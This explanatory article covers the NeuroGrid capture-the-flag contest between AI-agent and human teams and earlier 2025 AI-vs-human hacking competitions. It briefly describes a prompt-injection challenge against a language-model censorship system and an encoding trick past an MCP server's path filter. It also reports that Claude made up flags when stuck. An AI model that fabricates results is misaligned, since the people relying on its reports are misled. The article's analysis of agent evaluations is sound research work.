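# The NeuroGrid hacking competition between AI-agent teams and human teams

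## Hacking competitions and the AI agents that enter them

NeuroGrid was a 72-hour hacking competition that Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran in November 2025. It had two parallel contests on the same 36 challenges, one for teams working through AI agents and one for people without them. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares 120 agent teams with 958 human-only teams. It reports that the agent teams did better on average, although the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best agent team solved 32.

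### How a capture-the-flag contest works

Competitions of this kind are called capture the flag, or CTF. The organiser prepares systems or files with deliberate weaknesses and hides a string of text, the flag, in each. A player should be able to reach the flag only by exploiting the weakness or solving the puzzle around it. Players submit the flag to earn points and prove they did the work. This is legal because players attack only what the organiser has set up for them. Hack The Box's introduction for new players, *HTB Capture The Flag*, puts every other system off limits.

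SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account of a contest that dates back to 1996, describes two main formats for hacking competitions. In an attack/defence contest, every team runs the same set of vulnerable services and has to keep its own running while breaking into everyone else's. In a jeopardy contest, named after the American quiz show, teams solve separate challenges in any order, with no opponent defending. NeuroGrid was a jeopardy contest, which makes it easier to compare agents with people because every team faces the same challenges and a solve doesn't depend on how good the opposition was. The format also leaves out much of what a real attacker has to deal with, such as a defender who might notice the attack.

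Take an invented challenge, probably much easier than a real one. The board lists it under cryptography as "The Keeper's Log", with a short description: a lighthouse keeper disguises his notes whenever fog comes in, and last night the fog lasted three hours. A text file comes with it. The player downloads the file and finds a single line:

`KWE{irj_oliwv_dw_qrrq}`

Flags on Hack The Box's platform usually consist of HTB followed by a phrase in curly brackets, so this looks like an encoded flag. K comes three places after H, W three after T, and E three after B, which fits the three hours of fog. Moving every letter back three places gives `HTB{fog_lifts_at_noon}`. The player pastes that into the submission box, the platform checks it against the stored answer, and the team's score goes up.

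Real challenges often add a live target. Hack The Box's *What is a CTF?* describes the usual routine, in which the team presses a button, the platform starts a container (a small, isolated copy of the vulnerable system), and the team receives the container's network address. If the challenge also comes with files, they are often the source code of the program running in the container. The team can then study the code and rehearse an attack on its own machine before trying it on the live copy, which holds the real flag.

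One challenge can also hold several flags. *Neurogrid CTF*, an account by an entrant in the AI contest (0ca, 2025), reports that the 36 NeuroGrid challenges had 45 flags in total, including five in a single forensics challenge. A team's flag count can therefore differ from the number of challenges it finished, which matters when reading published scores.

Teams on Hack The Box's platform also earn points, and a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it. In the company's example, a challenge starts at 300 base points plus 700 bonus points, and its value drops if many teams solve it quickly. A team's rank therefore depends on which challenges it solved as well as how many, and two teams with the same number of solves can rank quite differently. If two teams tie on points, the one that solved its final challenge first wins.

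### Nine domains and four levels

NeuroGrid's challenges came from nine subject areas, or domains.

| Domain | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| AI | Trick or break into software built around a language model |
| Blockchain | Find the flaw in programs that hold digital money, and exploit it |
| Coding | Write a program that solves a set puzzle |
| Cryptography | Recover a secret from weak or misused encryption |
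| Forensics | Reconstruct what happened from files, logs and other traces |
| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | Take control of a running program through its mistakes, often in how it handles memory |
| Reversing | Work out what a program does without its source code |
| Secure coding | Repair vulnerable code |
| Web | Find a weakness in a web application |

The AI domain is the newest of these and needs the most explanation. *Neurogrid CTF*, a series of posts by diemoeve, a solo entrant in the human-only contest, describes four challenges. One of them, FuseJi Book, was a prompt injection challenge in which the player had to write text that would get past a censorship system built on a language model. Secure coding differs from the other domains because the player fixes a system instead of breaking into it. In one such challenge, diemoeve reports, the player had to correct memory errors in the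 part of a bus-ticketing system that read incoming data.

The challenge descriptions were written as Japanese-themed stories, and players had to identify the technical task within them. In a forensics challenge that diemoeve reproduces, a character called Shiori arrives at a stone outpost to find its shrine server cold and its guardians gone. The player receives a set of Linux logs and process records and has to find out how an intruder got in.

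Each challenge also had a difficulty label of very easy, easy, medium or hard. In 0ca's list of challenges, at least seven of the nine domains had one challenge at each level. Secure coding had two medium challenges and no hard one. Hack The Box's page for a May 2026 event, *The biggest global CTF for business teams*, gives a range from very easy to "insane", a level above hard that NeuroGrid did not use.

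These difficulty labels are the organiser's estimates and can be wrong. The bus-ticketing challenge was labelled medium, but according to diemoeve, only three entrants in the human-only contest solved it. Hack The Box's scoring accounts for such errors, because a challenge that few teams solve keeps its points whatever its label, but an average over all the "medium" challenges does not.

### Agents, harnesses and the people beside them

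A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that can also run commands, read the results and choose the next command, over many steps, to reach a goal. The software that makes this possible, called the harness, gives the model its tools and its memory of earlier steps, and repeats this cycle.

With the lighthouse challenge, the loop might go like this. The harness sends the model the description and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to print the file, and the harness does so and returns the disguised line. The model then writes a short script that shifts the letters by every possible amount, and the harness runs it. One of the 25 results begins with HTB, so the model replies with a request to submit it. On a harder challenge, the same loop can run for hundreds of steps, most of them unsuccessful, until the agent finds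 a flag or the money runs out.

The harness affects how far a given model gets. Every model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a harness that returns too much output wastes it. 0ca blamed this for some of the trouble that models have with pwn challenges, where a debugger prints screenfuls of detail at each step. 0ca's own harness, BoxPwnr, began as what *Welcome to My Blog* calls a fun experiment to see how far language models could get with Hack The Box's machines on their own. At NeuroGrid, 0ca ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 first in BoxPwnr and later in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and credited Claude Code with three more solves. This is suggestive at best, because the challenges were left over from earlier rounds and BoxPwnr might have solved some of them on another attempt.

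"Human in the loop" means that someone directs, restarts or checks an agent as it works, to widely varying degrees. In the light version 0ca described, the person launched the agent, noticed when it stopped, and encouraged it to try something else when it gave up. In the heavy version, the person makes the decisions and the model helps. *Attack of the Agents* (b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0, 2025) describes mostly the heavy version in an internal trial at Hack The Box. The models suggested approaches, decoded clues and analysed code, while staff steered and verified the results. One agent in the trial needed only minimal input from a user and solved four of the ten challenges, all of which were easy or very easy.

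For some events, Hack The Box specifies how much of the work AI may do. The rules for its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark let players use AI to summarise logs, draft scripts or brainstorm, but require "human-led problem solving at every step" and put fully autonomous solving outside the event's scope. The NeuroGrid report is much less clear about the human's role. It describes the AI contest's entrants as working with "human-in-the-loop oversight", and calls them "AI-agent teams" in some places and "AI-augmented teams" in others. The first name suggests software competing by itself, and the second suggests a person using a powerful tool. A flag counts the same in the results whether an agent found it overnight or an expert guided an agent to it over several hours, so the AI contest's solve rates measure the combined performance of model, harness and person, in unknown proportions.

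### How an agent reaches the platform

A human player starts containers and submits flags by clicking on a web page, but the agent teams did this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, which created MCP, describes it as an open standard for connecting AI applications with tools and data sources. Because MCP is a standard, a service can build one connection, called an MCP server, that any compatible model or harness can use. There were 10,000 active servers by December 2025, when Anthropic donated MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation, according to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2025).

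Hack The Box added an MCP server to its CTF platform in June 2025. An agent can use it to look up events and challenges, start and stop challenge containers, read scores and solve counts, and submit a flag and learn immediately whether it is right (b3rt0ll0, pzyc0 and Gmar, 2025, *Introducing the MCP Server for CTF competitions at Hack The Box*). The user first generates a personal token, a kind of password that links the agent to the user's account (b3rt0ll0, 2025, *Integrating AI tools into cyber team assessments*). The near-autonomous agent in the company's internal trial used the scoreboard functions to check point values and submission statistics and pick out the easier challenges first.

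These functions don't do any hacking. The harness runs the commands that examine a file or attack a container, usually on the entrant's own machines. The functions as described cover only the start of a challenge and the submission of a flag, so any record of what happened in between has to come from the entrant. Accounts like 0ca's are valuable because 0ca published transcripts of the attempts, so outsiders can see what the model did at each step.

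A similar gap exists on the human side. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* lists three settings for an event: one forbids AI (the default), one makes it optional, and one admits only participants who use MCP. The first setting closes the agent's connection to the platform, but by itself it can't stop a player from copying a challenge description into a chatbot. b3rt0ll0 and colleagues cite research in the company's community in which 63% of participants were already using tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot during events. "Human-only" is therefore best read as the rule a team entered under. If some teams broke it, the human results would overstate what unaided people achieved, and the measured advantage of the agent teams would be too small.

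### What Hack The Box sells

Hack The Box launched in 2017 under Haris Pylarinos, who is still its chief executive. In *Redefining Cyber Mastery*, the company claims to have more than 5 million members and more than 800 enterprise customers, and to have supported about 1,200 CTFs and other events. Many of its public competitions are free to enter. Much of its business is with employers, who can buy courses and practice labs for their staff, as well as credits to run their own CTFs. According to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box adds crisis simulations and SOC training* (2026), the company now offers a simulated security operations centre, where analysts practise sorting through alerts, and crisis exercises that also test executive decision-making.

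In a study that Hack The Box commissioned, the consultancy Forrester estimated that a typical customer with a security workforce of about 300 would pay $272,000 in subscription fees over three years. The annual fee depends on the number of users and the modules they take.

Testing AI agents is the newer part of Hack The Box's business. On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after NeuroGrid, the company launched AI Range, which *Hack The Box launches the world's first AI cyber range* (Ophie, 2025) describes as a controlled environment for testing security agents alongside human operators. The company released a version for corporate security teams in October 2026. *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this version scores a customer's agents on specific security jobs, and that the company also offers a scoring system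 for the people who direct agents, including whether they recognise an agent's errors and know when to step in.

The organiser sells both training for people and testing for AI agents, so it had a financial interest in NeuroGrid's result. Customers might have questioned paying to train people if the agents had solved everything, and few would have paid to have their own agents tested if the agents had failed. The report's message is that agents help a great deal and that their benefits depend on skilled people to direct them, which suits both businesses. The report's cover addresses chief information security officers, the executives in charge of corporate security, under the heading "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025", and its recommendations include spending on training.

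This commercial interest is a reason to read the report carefully, but it gives little reason to doubt the basic counts, because the platform accepts or rejects each flag and entrants could follow the scoreboard during the contest. It could more easily affect the analysts' later choices, such as which teams to include in an average, how to calculate it, and which jobs the results are taken to represent.

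## The first contests between AI agents and human teams, March to October 2025

In 2024, most published tests put AI agents well below competent human hackers. *Cybench* (2024) rated the difficulty of 40 professional-level CTF tasks by how long the first human team had taken to solve each one. Agents running that year's leading models solved no task that had taken people more than 11 minutes, unless the researchers broke it into steps. The hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, given ten attempts at each task, solved 19% of high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

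Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, argued that testers were not bringing out the models' full abilities. Working with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, they used a high-school-level benchmark on which earlier studies had reported success rates between 29% and 72%. In a basic harness, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks at the first attempt. The researchers then gave it more steps, a full record of its earlier commands, better tools, a planning stage and five attempts per task, and it solved 79. It solved 81 when a stronger model, o1-preview, did the planning. Some of these solutions may have come from memory, because the challenges were old and public, and one of the group's agents occasionally submitted flags from other tasks. A live contest with new challenges largely avoids that problem and also allows comparison with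 human teams.

### AI vs Human, 14–16 March 2025

Palisade and Hack The Box ran a 48-hour contest between AI agents and human teams in March 2025. It had 20 challenges, all in cryptography or reverse engineering. CTFtime, a site that tracks hacking competitions, lists their difficulty as very easy to medium. Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that the organisers chose challenges players could solve on their own machines, to make entry easier for agents. They aimed for a level at which Palisade's older agent, React&Plan, would solve about half.

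Of the 403 registered teams, 158 (152 human teams and six AI teams) solved at least one challenge. Palisade was one of the six AI teams and ran two agents, so the table has seven rows.

| Agent | Origin | Solved (of 20) | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Custom harness, about 500 hours of work | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Off-the-shelf coding agent with a CTF prompt | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | Entry from a frontier AI lab | 19 | 30 |
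| imperturbable | Existing agents with adjusted prompts, 17 hours of work | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Entry from researchers | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | Entry from an individual | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade's 2024 design | 14 | 66 |

React&Plan solved 14 challenges where the organisers had expected about ten, so the set was easier than they intended. Four agents then reached the same limit of 19 and differed only in speed, although one had taken 500 hours of engineering, another had taken 17 hours of prompt-writing, and another was an off-the-shelf product. The extra engineering may still have been useful, since challenges this easy left little room for it to improve the score. The prompt-writing was fairly mundane, as the person behind imperturbable mostly told the model to inspect the task properly before choosing a strategy and to stop guessing flags based on what sounded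 plausible.

CAI placed 20th, which Petrov and Volkov report as both the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. The percentages differ so much because many teams in open contests like this one register but never solve a challenge.

Other accounts give slightly different counts of the agents. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of the eight AI teams had 19 solves. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) ranks Claude 30th overall and fourth of the eight AI teams. Claude is almost certainly FCT, which had the same rank and score, but FCT is third in Palisade's list. The three accounts would agree if Palisade's list omitted an agent with 19 solves and a rank in the twenties.

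On the challenges they could solve, the agents were about as fast as the best people. When Petrov and Volkov asked the leading human teams how they had kept up, the players credited long experience of professional competition. Anthropic reports that Claude and the fastest human team were level for roughly the first 17 minutes, after correcting for Claude's 32-minute late start. The researcher launching Claude was moving into a new apartment that day and returned to the move while it worked. Part of Claude's speed came from running several copies at once on different challenges.

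Every agent missed the same challenge, while 19 of about 150 active human teams solved all 20. Hack The Box suggested that the solution may have required inspecting a program's memory while it ran, or that the program's code may have been too heavily scrambled. The first explanation assumes that agents can read code but not run it, which is wrong for at least some of these entrants, since Claude Code can run programs. The challenge may simply have been the hardest in the set, as Anthropic reports that only about 14% of human teams solved it, the lowest human solve rate of the 20. CAI also had far less time to try than the contest allowed. *CAI* (2025) reports that the agent's developers switched it off after three hours.

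### Cyber Apocalypse, 21–26 March 2025

Five days later the agents competed in a much broader contest, Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse. The 2025 edition had 62 challenges in 11 categories, and about two-thirds of the challenges required players to interact with a remote machine. It drew 8,129 teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one challenge.

Only two of the AI teams from the earlier contest entered, with four agents between them. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished 859th. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had solved 19 of 20 challenges a week earlier, solved five, and its other two agents solved three and two. Petrov and Volkov blame their harness, which they had not designed for remote machines. That probably explains most of the poor results, but about 20 of the challenges needed no remote machine, and the Claude Code agent solved at most a quarter of those.

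CAI's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its developers again stopped it after three hours, this time in a five-day event. *CAI* gives its position then as 22nd, with 30 of 77 flags. Many human teams had probably barely started by that point, so 22nd place overstates the agent's performance. Its final ranking of 859th understates it, because everyone else had five days. It is unknown where the agent would have finished on a full run.

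Petrov and Volkov used the same contest to estimate the agents' "time horizon", a measure that the evaluation group METR had introduced for software tasks. They measured how long human teams took on each challenge, from first opening it to submitting the flag, and estimated that agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took human teams about one hour. That is well above Cybench's 11 minutes, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Cybench's is based on the first team to finish.

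The estimate has errors in both directions. The human times measure elapsed time, which can include meals, sleep and work on other challenges, so they overstate the horizon. The agents' failures include challenges that CAI might have solved in its fourth hour and others that Palisade's harness couldn't reach, and counting these as failures lowers the estimate. One hour is probably the right order of magnitude, but the data don't support much more precision.

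### Claude in student and professional contests

AI vs Human was one of seven competitions that Anthropic had entered by August 2025. Anthropic entered one of the earliest, a large student contest called PicoCTF, on a whim. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas was in a hotel when he realised that the contest had started, and he pasted the first challenge into Claude's ordinary chat page. The company's best available model at the time was Claude Sonnet 3.7.

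| Contest (2025) | Type | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC qualifier, 8 February | College teams defend networks | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, 7–17 March | Jeopardy, for students | 297th of 10,460; 32 of 41 challenges |
| AI vs Human, 14–16 March | Jeopardy, open | 30th of 161; 19 of 20 |
| Western Regional CCDC final, 28 March | College teams defend networks | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, 4 April | Jeopardy, elite | No challenges solved |
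| DEF CON qualifier, 12–14 April | Elite | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb, 24–26 June | Invited technology companies | 39th of about 180; 15 of 30 |

Within a month of placing in the top 3% of a student contest, Claude scored zero in two contests at the top professional level. About 70% of the human teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude did no worse there than the typical entrant. An agent's standing depended heavily on which contest its owner picked. According to the abstract of Lucas's 2025 DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, Claude made up flags at PlaidCTF when it got stuck.

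At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more in two days.

Claude's results in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) need some discounting. The organisers attack the teams' networks live, and Anthropic acknowledges that they went easier on Claude in the qualifier. In the final, Claude did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras, as the students did. It failed completely on one server in the final, which played an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The drawings of fish filled Claude's context, the harness summarised the session for a fresh copy of the model, and the fresh copy had no record of the attempt to log in. Lucas told Axios that a person would have pressed Control-C to stop the animation.

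Newer models did better against strong opposition later in the year. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests, either pasting challenges into ChatGPT or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025). At the qualifier for ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated events, GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams, finishing between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world.

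One of the challenges GPT-5 solved there was a cryptography challenge called Empties, which supplied 19 signed messages and the code that had signed them. Each signature combined a secret key with a scrambled form of the message, then flipped some of the resulting bits at random to hide the key. Random flips hide a bit perfectly only if they happen half the time, and here they happened about 42% of the time. GPT-5 worked out how to extract 760 noisy readings of each bit of the key, which was enough to determine the bit from the small bias. This took GPT-5 35 minutes. The 32 human teams that solved the challenge did so a median of nearly six hours after its release, though the fastest took 25 minutes.

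GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across all three contests, so a few hard solves raised its rankings a lot. The comparison with Claude's zeros in April is also loose, because the model and the contests were different. Still, the change in half a year is large, and top competitors had begun to use AI models too. At the DEF CON finals in August, teams solved two challenges with major help from AI, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026).

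### The Dragos industrial contest, 29–31 October 2025

Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, runs an annual 48-hour CTF on their security. More than 1,200 teams entered in 2025. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI, entered the agent and published the hour-by-hour scores. This account therefore comes from a vendor, but its final scores for the leading teams match the organiser's apart from small deductions for hints.

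*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI started slowly, with 2,900 points after two hours to the leading human team's 7,300. CAI then overtook every other team and led at hours seven and eight. It reached 10,000 points in 5.4 hours, 37% faster than the average pace of the eventual top five, though the fastest human team reached that score only ten minutes later.

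CAI earned some of its points easily. In a 400-point reversing challenge, players received a suspicious program with instructions not to run it and a hint that the task was "way simpler than string theory". CAI listed the readable text strings in the file, searched them for the word "flag", and found the flag.

CAI finished sixth after Alias Robotics stopped it at hour 24, but it probably would not have won if it had kept running. In the hourly scores, a human team, Gr1dGuardi4ns, was back in the lead by hour ten, at about the time the operators first let CAI sit idle. CAI resumed and made its last solve at 20.3 hours. By then it had run out of promising targets and had failed to solve Moot Force, a 1,000-point challenge, even with human help. The top three teams all solved Moot Force and finished about 1,000 points ahead of CAI, so this one challenge accounts for almost the whole gap. CAI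 might have solved it with another day, but its record up to then gives little reason to expect so.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also say that they took every available hint, which lowered their final score. According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, each hint deducted at most one point. The lost points may be why CAI ranked last among the three teams that solved 32 challenges, but they can't have kept it from first place. Dragos counts 33 challenges and says that three teams solved them all, while Alias Robotics counts 34, including one that nobody solved.

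People helped CAI by fetching the challenges, submitting its flags and giving it minimal hints. The developers partly blame this manual work for the slow first hours.

### How Hack The Box connected agents to its platform

Hack The Box had already built an MCP server to remove that manual work, and had announced it on 16 June 2025. b3rt0ll0 and colleagues justified the server by arguing that security staff already work with automated tools and that CTFs had not caught up. They expected models to take over the simpler challenges and organisers to respond with harder, more creative ones.

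Before the release, the company tested the server with its own staff in an event called Attack of the Agents. The ten challenges, five labelled very easy and five easy, covered reversing, cryptography, forensics and web. The winner, who had no background in security, solved all ten in 38 minutes. b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0 compared this with an average of 4.3 hours in the Hack The Box community and 1.2 hours for its top 25 performers.

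The comparison is weak. No more than six people used the system at the same time, and b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0 describe no group of colleagues who tried the same challenges without AI. A novice finishing in 38 minutes is decent evidence that models could handle challenges of this level with a person guiding them, but it doesn't show how much faster they make a typical user. The trial was more useful as a check that the connection worked.

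On 28 July the company opened the server to all players, as b3rt0ll0 announced. The setting that admits only MCP users allowed a separate contest for agents. The server does no hacking itself, so it did not solve the harness problems Palisade had at Cyber Apocalypse.

### Few entrants and easy challenges

None of these contests had enough agents to show what a typical AI team could do. AI vs Human had six AI teams and Cyber Apocalypse had two, and both counts include Palisade. Palisade had invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, but none accepted. The AI entrants were mostly agent developers, who knew far more about getting results from a model than an ordinary security analyst would. Averages over such a small and unusual group mean little, so the reports focused on the best agent's rank.

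The agents did best on a narrow range of tasks. The contest in which they scored 95% covered two domains and had no challenges above medium difficulty. Cyber Apocalypse had more varied tasks, but no agent there both had a suitable harness and competed for the full event. Claude faced the hardest challenges in April and solved none. The makers of CAI still called jeopardy contests "a solved game" in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which also covers their win at NeuroGrid.

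The human teams were also an uncertain basis for comparison. In AI vs Human, they ranged from casual players to members of internationally ranked teams, so an agent could beat most of them without challenging the best. Some people in such contests also used AI themselves. At another event, HackYeah, Reworr and colleagues observed that at least one in four CTF participants did.

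## How the two NeuroGrid contests were run in November 2025

NeuroGrid was a much bigger test of agents than earlier contests, with 120 active AI-agent teams compared with six in AI vs Human. Its challenges covered nine domains and ranged from very easy to hard. Hack The Box also separated agents from people by running two events side by side, "The Ultimate AI Security Showdown" for AI-agent teams and "Human-Only 2025" for people without agents. According to 0ca, the Showdown was the first AI-only CTF the company had hosted.

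Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of agents and people on real-world security tasks, but it was only partly controlled. The company gave both groups the same challenges and, at least nominally, the same time, while entrants chose which contest to join. Any gap between the groups therefore combines the effect of the agents with existing differences between the people. Someone who can set up a hacking agent probably knows more about programming and security than the average entrant in a public contest, which would make the agents look more effective than they are. However, strong CTF players who enjoy solving challenges themselves had a reason to pick the human-only contest. To separate these effects, Hack The Box would have needed to take a single pool of teams and randomly choose which ones got agents.

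NeuroGrid put human teams and AI-agent teams in separate contests. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) describes it as a cleaner test than a later Hack The Box event in which some teams had both human members and agents.

### The same challenges, scored separately

Accounts from both contests support the company's statement that the two groups faced the same 36 challenges. 0ca, from the AI contest, and diemoeve, from the human-only one, list the same four challenges in the AI domain with the same difficulty labels: Markov Scrolls (very easy), FuseJi Book (easy), Hai Tsukemono (medium) and Ink Vaults (hard). Both also list the bus-ticketing challenge as medium.

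The 36 challenges contained 45 flags, and published scores count either flags or challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose agent CAI won the AI contest, report its score as 41 of 45 flags. Hack The Box reports the best AI team's score as 32 of 36 challenges. The two scores are consistent if the four missing flags belonged to four different challenges.

Points are less useful than either count for comparing the groups. A challenge's value depends on how many teams solve it, so the same solve was probably worth different amounts in two contests of such different sizes. A team's points total in one contest is therefore a poor guide to where it would have ranked in the other. Hack The Box sensibly compares the share of challenges solved.

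### What an agent could do through MCP

0ca reports that the AI contest required MCP for starting containers and submitting flags, so 0ca had to adapt BoxPwnr to support it. Through MCP, an agent could list the challenges, get any files that came with one, start a container and submit a flag for an immediate check. It could also look up the scores, the solve counts and the members of its own team, according to b3rt0ll0 and colleagues.

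This mainly removed the manual work that CAI's developers had partly blamed for its slow start at the Dragos contest. It gave agents little advantage over people, who could do the same things on the website in a few clicks.

The immediate check on each flag may have helped agents more than people. In FuseJi Book, diemoeve tried to make the censorship system reveal its flag in reverse, and the system produced plausible flags that turned out to be fake. A person might be suspicious of these anyway. Agents are known to invent flags when they get stuck, as Claude did at PlaidCTF, and when a submission is rejected they can see that they need to keep working. An attacker in a real network gets no such feedback. Hack The Box's report mentions no limit on wrong submissions or penalty for them, so it is unclear how freely a team could guess.

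MCP also had an unrelated role at NeuroGrid as a target. In three of the four AI-domain challenges, players had to break into an invented MCP server. In Markov Scrolls, for example, the server was supposed to provide documents from one folder. It removed the characters that would let a visitor leave that folder, but did so before decoding the request, so diemoeve got past the filter by encoding the slashes. People in the human-only contest therefore also had to use MCP for these challenges, though diemoeve did so with a short handwritten script.

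### How long the contests lasted

Hack The Box says NeuroGrid ran for 72 hours, from 20 to 23 November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) gives the same figure, but it summarizes the company's findings, so it is not independent confirmation. diemoeve calls the human-only event a four-day CTF, which is consistent with 72 hours, since an event running from midday on Thursday to midday on Sunday would span four calendar days.

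The accounts from the AI contest are harder to reconcile with the 72 hours that Hack The Box reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call it a 78-hour marathon, and 0ca dates it from 20 to 24 November. (0ca's page gives the year as 2024, which must be a misprint, since the models it names came out later.) A 72-hour event that starts at any time on 20 November ends on the 23rd, but a 78-hour event that starts that evening runs into the 24th. The two accounts would agree if the AI contest had started in the evening and run about six hours longer than Hack The Box reports.

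This evidence is weak, because time zones or loose dating could explain 0ca's version. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are also careless with durations elsewhere. They list 72 hours for Cyber Apocalypse, which lasted five days, and give CAI's running time at NeuroGrid as 48 hours in one place and 43 in another. The organiser's figure of 72 hours is safer. If the AI contest did run for 78 hours and the human-only contest closed after 72, the agents had about 8% more time, which is too little to matter much.

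The number of hours each team worked matters more, but Hack The Box does not report it. Sharing a time limit did not give the two groups equal working time. People have to sleep, and many entrants in a public contest have other plans for the weekend. Agents can work through the night, but only while someone pays for the model and restarts them when they stop. One of CAI's rivals joined 15 hours late, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

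### From registered teams to active ones

Hack The Box counts 156 registered teams in the AI contest and 1,337 in the human-only contest. Of these, 120 AI-agent teams (about 77%) and 958 human-only teams (about 72%) attempted at least one challenge. The company's main comparison includes only these active teams.

Leaving out teams that never attempted a challenge is reasonable, and it favours neither side much because the percentages are similar. If Hack The Box had averaged over every registered team instead, the agents' solve rate would have been about 7% higher relative to the human one. Some of the company's figures include only the 87 AI-agent teams and 441 human-only teams that solved at least one challenge.

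The weak point is that Hack The Box does not define "attempt". If it means submitting a flag, right or wrong, the human average would leave out a person who spent an evening on a challenge and gave up without submitting anything, which would make people look better. If it only means starting a container, a person who started one out of curiosity and left would count as a team that had failed 36 challenges. Agents might also meet either definition more easily than people, since a harness can start containers and submit guesses automatically.

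Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe 155 AI teams "competing head-to-head". Hack The Box counted 156 sign-ups, and a late registration could explain the difference. About a quarter of the teams that signed up never made an attempt, so CAI beat a smaller field than this description suggests.

There were also about eight times as many active human-only teams as active AI-agent teams (958 to 120). This favors the humans in a comparison of the best teams, because a larger field is more likely to include an exceptional team, but it doesn't bias a comparison of averages. The top human score of 36 out of 36 may partly reflect the larger field.

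### One person can be a team

diemoeve entered the human-only contest alone, under the name "Legendary Queue", and finished in the top four. diemoeve describes this as the top four "out of 1337 players", which is the number that Hack The Box gives for registered teams. Similarly, where diemoeve writes that only three "players" solved the bus-ticketing challenge, the scoreboard was presumably counting teams. A team at NeuroGrid was an entry on the scoreboard, with one person or several behind it.

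Hack The Box publishes no team sizes for either contest, so the number of people who took part is unknown. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse contest in March had 18,369 participants in 8,129 teams, or about 2.3 people per team. At that ratio, NeuroGrid's 958 active human-only teams would have had around 2,200 members, but the true number could easily be well above or below that.

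This makes it hard to draw conclusions about individual workers from the results. Four people can divide the challenges by speciality and put in four times the hours of a solo player like diemoeve, yet both entries count as one human-only team. The AI contest had the same problem, since 0ca was one person on a limited budget, while CAI came from a company and the paper about its win has seven authors. If three people without agents solved as much as one person with an agent, Hack The Box's figures would show a tie, although output per person was three times as high with the agent.

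diemoeve's result shows that a very good player could compete with full teams. It says little about the typical human-only entrant, and Hack The Box gives few other clues, since its report contains no breakdown by occupation, experience or age. The contest probably attracted the usual mixture of students, hobbyists and professionals, but the company has published nothing that would show the proportions.

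The competition set people using conventional tools against people using AI agents. In the human-only contest, diemoeve wrote scripts to send requests to the challenge servers and process the responses, which is ordinary practice in a CTF.

### Whether people in the human-only contest used AI

The name of the human-only contest strongly implies a ban on AI, as does the platform's default event setting, which forbids AI. But Hack The Box's report, its press release and Help Net Security's coverage don't give the wording of any rule for the contest or explain how the company enforced it. It is therefore unknown whether the ban extended to asking a chatbot for a hint, whether anyone checked, and whether Hack The Box disqualified any teams.

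The platform's AI switch could not have enforced a ban on AI by itself, because it blocks only the MCP connection and not a chatbot in another window, though a July 2025 guide by b3rt0ll0 tells instructors who want to test raw skills that they can simply "toggle off the AI".

It is hard to estimate how many players would have used one. Hack The Box's survey figure of 63% is of limited help because the company has described it in two ways. In June 2025, b3rt0ll0 and colleagues presented it as the share of participants who used AI tools during events, but six weeks later b3rt0ll0 presented it as the share of players who used them in their daily tasks. The second group could include many people who would never use AI in a contest that forbade it. The observation at HackYeah that at least one in four CTF participants used AI is more relevant, but that was a different event.

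If a quarter of the human-only teams used a chatbot, and it doubled the number of challenges they solved, the human average would be 25% higher than without AI. The agents' true advantage over unaided people would then be 25% larger than the published one. Both figures are guesses, and a ban would probably have kept the real share of teams using chatbots lower. But the example shows that moderate rule-breaking could shift the result noticeably without reversing it.

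### How much people did in the AI contest

The AI-agent teams didn't work entirely without humans either. Hack The Box's report mentions "human-in-the-loop oversight" as if it were required, but the company's press release says that AI-agent teams "often" worked this way, which suggests that some ran with little or no supervision. 0ca says agents competed autonomously in the event, but also used a more interactive method, with an AI coding tool called Cursor, for five of the challenges.

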